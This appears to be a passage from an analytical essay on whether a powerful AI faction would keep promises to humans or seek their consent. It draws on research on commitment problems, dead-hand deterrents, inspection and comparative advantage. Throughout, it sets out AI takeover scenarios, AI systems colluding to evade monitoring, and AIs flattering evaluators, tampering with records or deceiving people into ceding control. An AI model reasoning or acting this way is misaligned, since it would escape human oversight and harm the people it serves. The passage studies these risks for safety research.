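Humans have the same difficulty making believable promises to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that people couldn't credibly promise to respect an AI's right not to be shut down as its abilities grew. A faction might therefore refuse to leave people in control of anything that could stop it, even though that control would be a good way to reassure them.

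Some stronger parties break their promises much sooner than others. The Tlaxcalans kept some of their privileges for decades after the conquest of Mexico. The Nawab lost his government soon after he could no longer threaten to join another army.

### Contracts and control over the sources of power

A faction that wanted human help would have reason to look for a way to make its promises believable. Humans usually do this with contracts that courts will enforce. Salib and Goldstein accept that this wouldn't work for a pact in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue". They propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each side would then lose many small trades if it attacked.

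In their model, a side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gains 5,000 and ends the game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. An honest trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more from peace than it would have from a successful attack. Unlike the gunslingers, each side has come to prefer the other alive.

The calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. If a gain one trade later is worth δ times as much as a gain now, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year away at at least about 80 per cent of the same gain today. A less patient AI would do better to attack, even if trading could continue forever.

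Salib and Goldstein's result also requires that the trading have no fixed end. If both sides knew that human work would be useless to the AI in ten years, the remaining trades would eventually be worth less than an attack. People who foresaw this might attack first. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This is good evidence that trade can support peace, but neither community was about to stop needing the other.

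Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, each will keep the peace only if it expects the other to do so. Fearon doubts that this problem alone would cause two states much trouble, since they could talk. Salib and Goldstein are less confident about humans and AIs, who may misjudge each other's interests. They think legal rights for AIs would help by showing that humans intended to cooperate.

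Fearon suggests that the rising side hand over some of the sources of its power, a remedy that doesn't rely on promises. A faction could give people control of its chip factories and let them inspect every data centre. This would reassure them as long as they could keep the factories from a faction that might be better at planning and deception. Goldstein would also cap improvements in AI capabilities, which would slow the shift in power.

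Inspection could help with both. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a state will not try to build a decisive military advantage if its opponents can see everything it is doing, because they would attack before the new weapons were ready. Similarly, workers who could see that a faction had started building their replacements could strike at once. But Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and may improve in sudden jumps. An inspector could count the robots in a warehouse and still miss a software update that let them do twice as many jobs.

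States that lead in AI may face a similar problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, so that they have less reason to attack before the United States gets too strong. Those nations would at least still have armies while they judged the evidence, but people under an AI faction might have none.

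### Hostages, reputation and lasting work

Rulers once guaranteed treaties by handing over their children as hostages. An AI that could copy itself would lose little by handing over a copy, so people would have to hold something it couldn't easily replace. Salib and Goldstein mention the possibility of a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if the AI took over. They compare it to Russia's Dead Hand, which could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead.

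People would have to build such a system where the faction couldn't find it or switch it off. They would also have to convince the faction that it existed, which would make it easier to find. People often need the same resources an AI values most, such as power stations, so the faction might not believe a threat to destroy them, and an accident could be disastrous. The threat would also weaken as the faction learned to rebuild what it lost.

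A faction might keep its promises to people to protect its reputation with other AI systems. An ally that saw the faction betray humans might reasonably worry about being betrayed next. But allies that could inspect one another's code would have less need to judge one another by how they treated humans. Even without inspection, they might decide that a faction's betrayal of a weak partner is little evidence of how it will treat a strong one.

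Other AI systems might also punish a faction that attacked people. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagines a world in which AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A system that rebelled alone would fail because the others would stop it. Each system therefore has reason to behave as long as it expects the others to, but it may do better to join a rebellion if it expects one. Christiano compares this to a human coup or revolt. A war or some other shock could change those expectations, so a faction's concern for its reputation might protect people for years and then stop protecting them within days.

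The most hopeful remedy is a lasting role for human workers. Salib and Goldstein base it on comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade depends on what each party gives up to do a job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in legal fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers so it could spend its own time on mathematics.

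Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI, unlike a human lawyer, can copy itself. If it can cheaply make another copy and a robot to look after its computers, it doesn't have to give up any time on mathematics to maintain them. They think human comparative advantage could last a long time but isn't guaranteed.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose a woman's work is worth $10 a day to the faction, and the land that feeds her could produce $30 worth of electricity a day. If the faction can remove her cheaply, it gains more by taking the land, even though her work is useful.

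### Reasons to seek consent without needing it

None of these remedies would give people much protection from a faction that was selfish, self-sufficient and safe from attack. Whether such a faction asked for their consent would depend on what it wanted.

An AI faction might value consent for its own sake, perhaps because its developers had trained it to respect people's choices. Such a faction would hold votes that it could lose and obey the results. But an AI that cared this much about consent probably wouldn't have seized power without asking. It might have done so in an emergency, for instance to stop a worse AI, and held a vote afterwards.

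In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) thinks an AI that seized power could still have fairly good values. He argues that whether an AI takes over depends less on its long-term goals than on how strongly it is inclined to cooperate and respect the law. Training might fail to produce that inclination and still give the AI some concern for human welfare. He leans towards thinking that rule by such an AI would be less bad than rule by the kind of person who would take over the world.

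Davidson calls this a rough research note and gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. Future training may consist mostly of automated tasks that reward productivity much more than kindness, and a takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong. Even if his conclusion is right, an AI that cared about people's welfare might feed and protect them without asking what they wanted.

Training an AI to seek approval could also go wrong. Christiano describes how an AI trained on measured results might learn to flatter the people who judge it or tamper with the records they see. An AI that learned to want high approval ratings might be satisfied with a rigged vote or with support won by manipulation.

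The faction may also have inhibitions against force. Suppose an AI values successful rule by force at 100, failure at 0 and its best peaceful option at 60. It will attempt a forceful takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it dislikes using force enough to take 20 off the value of both success and failure, it needs a chance above 80 per cent. It will still use force if it is certain to win, because 80 is more than 60.

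A very capable AI might also find a way to take over that its inhibition didn't cover. An AI that refused to injure anyone might still cut off people's electricity or deceive them into giving it control. An inhibition is more likely to protect people from a weaker AI, which has fewer ways to succeed and more reason to avoid an attempt that might fail.

Finally, the faction might lose less by keeping the peace. If people used 1 per cent of the resources it wanted and taking that share by force would use up 3 per cent, the faction would do better to leave people alone. Better weapons could reverse this by cutting the losses from force to half a per cent. Salib and Goldstein think an AI could become very powerful before it reached that point, because wars destroy so much and peaceful trade creates new wealth.

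In his own article, Goldstein is more pessimistic about whether the two sides would make peace. Besides shifts in power, he worries that humans and AIs would disagree about who was likely to win. He also thinks they would struggle to agree on limits to a war, because an AI might have no cities or civilians that it wanted people to spare in return. Christiano worries instead that AI systems might easily win together even if each would lose by attacking people on its own, and he thinks peace becomes less stable the easier that joint takeover gets. These disagreements depend largely on how strong AI systems will be, compared with people and with one another, when they first have a realistic chance of taking over.

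If the faction kept the peace only to avoid the losses of a war, people would acquiesce to its terms because they expected to be defeated if they fought. Their acceptance would count as consent only if the faction let them refuse without punishment, and a faction that only wanted to avoid those losses would have no reason to do that.
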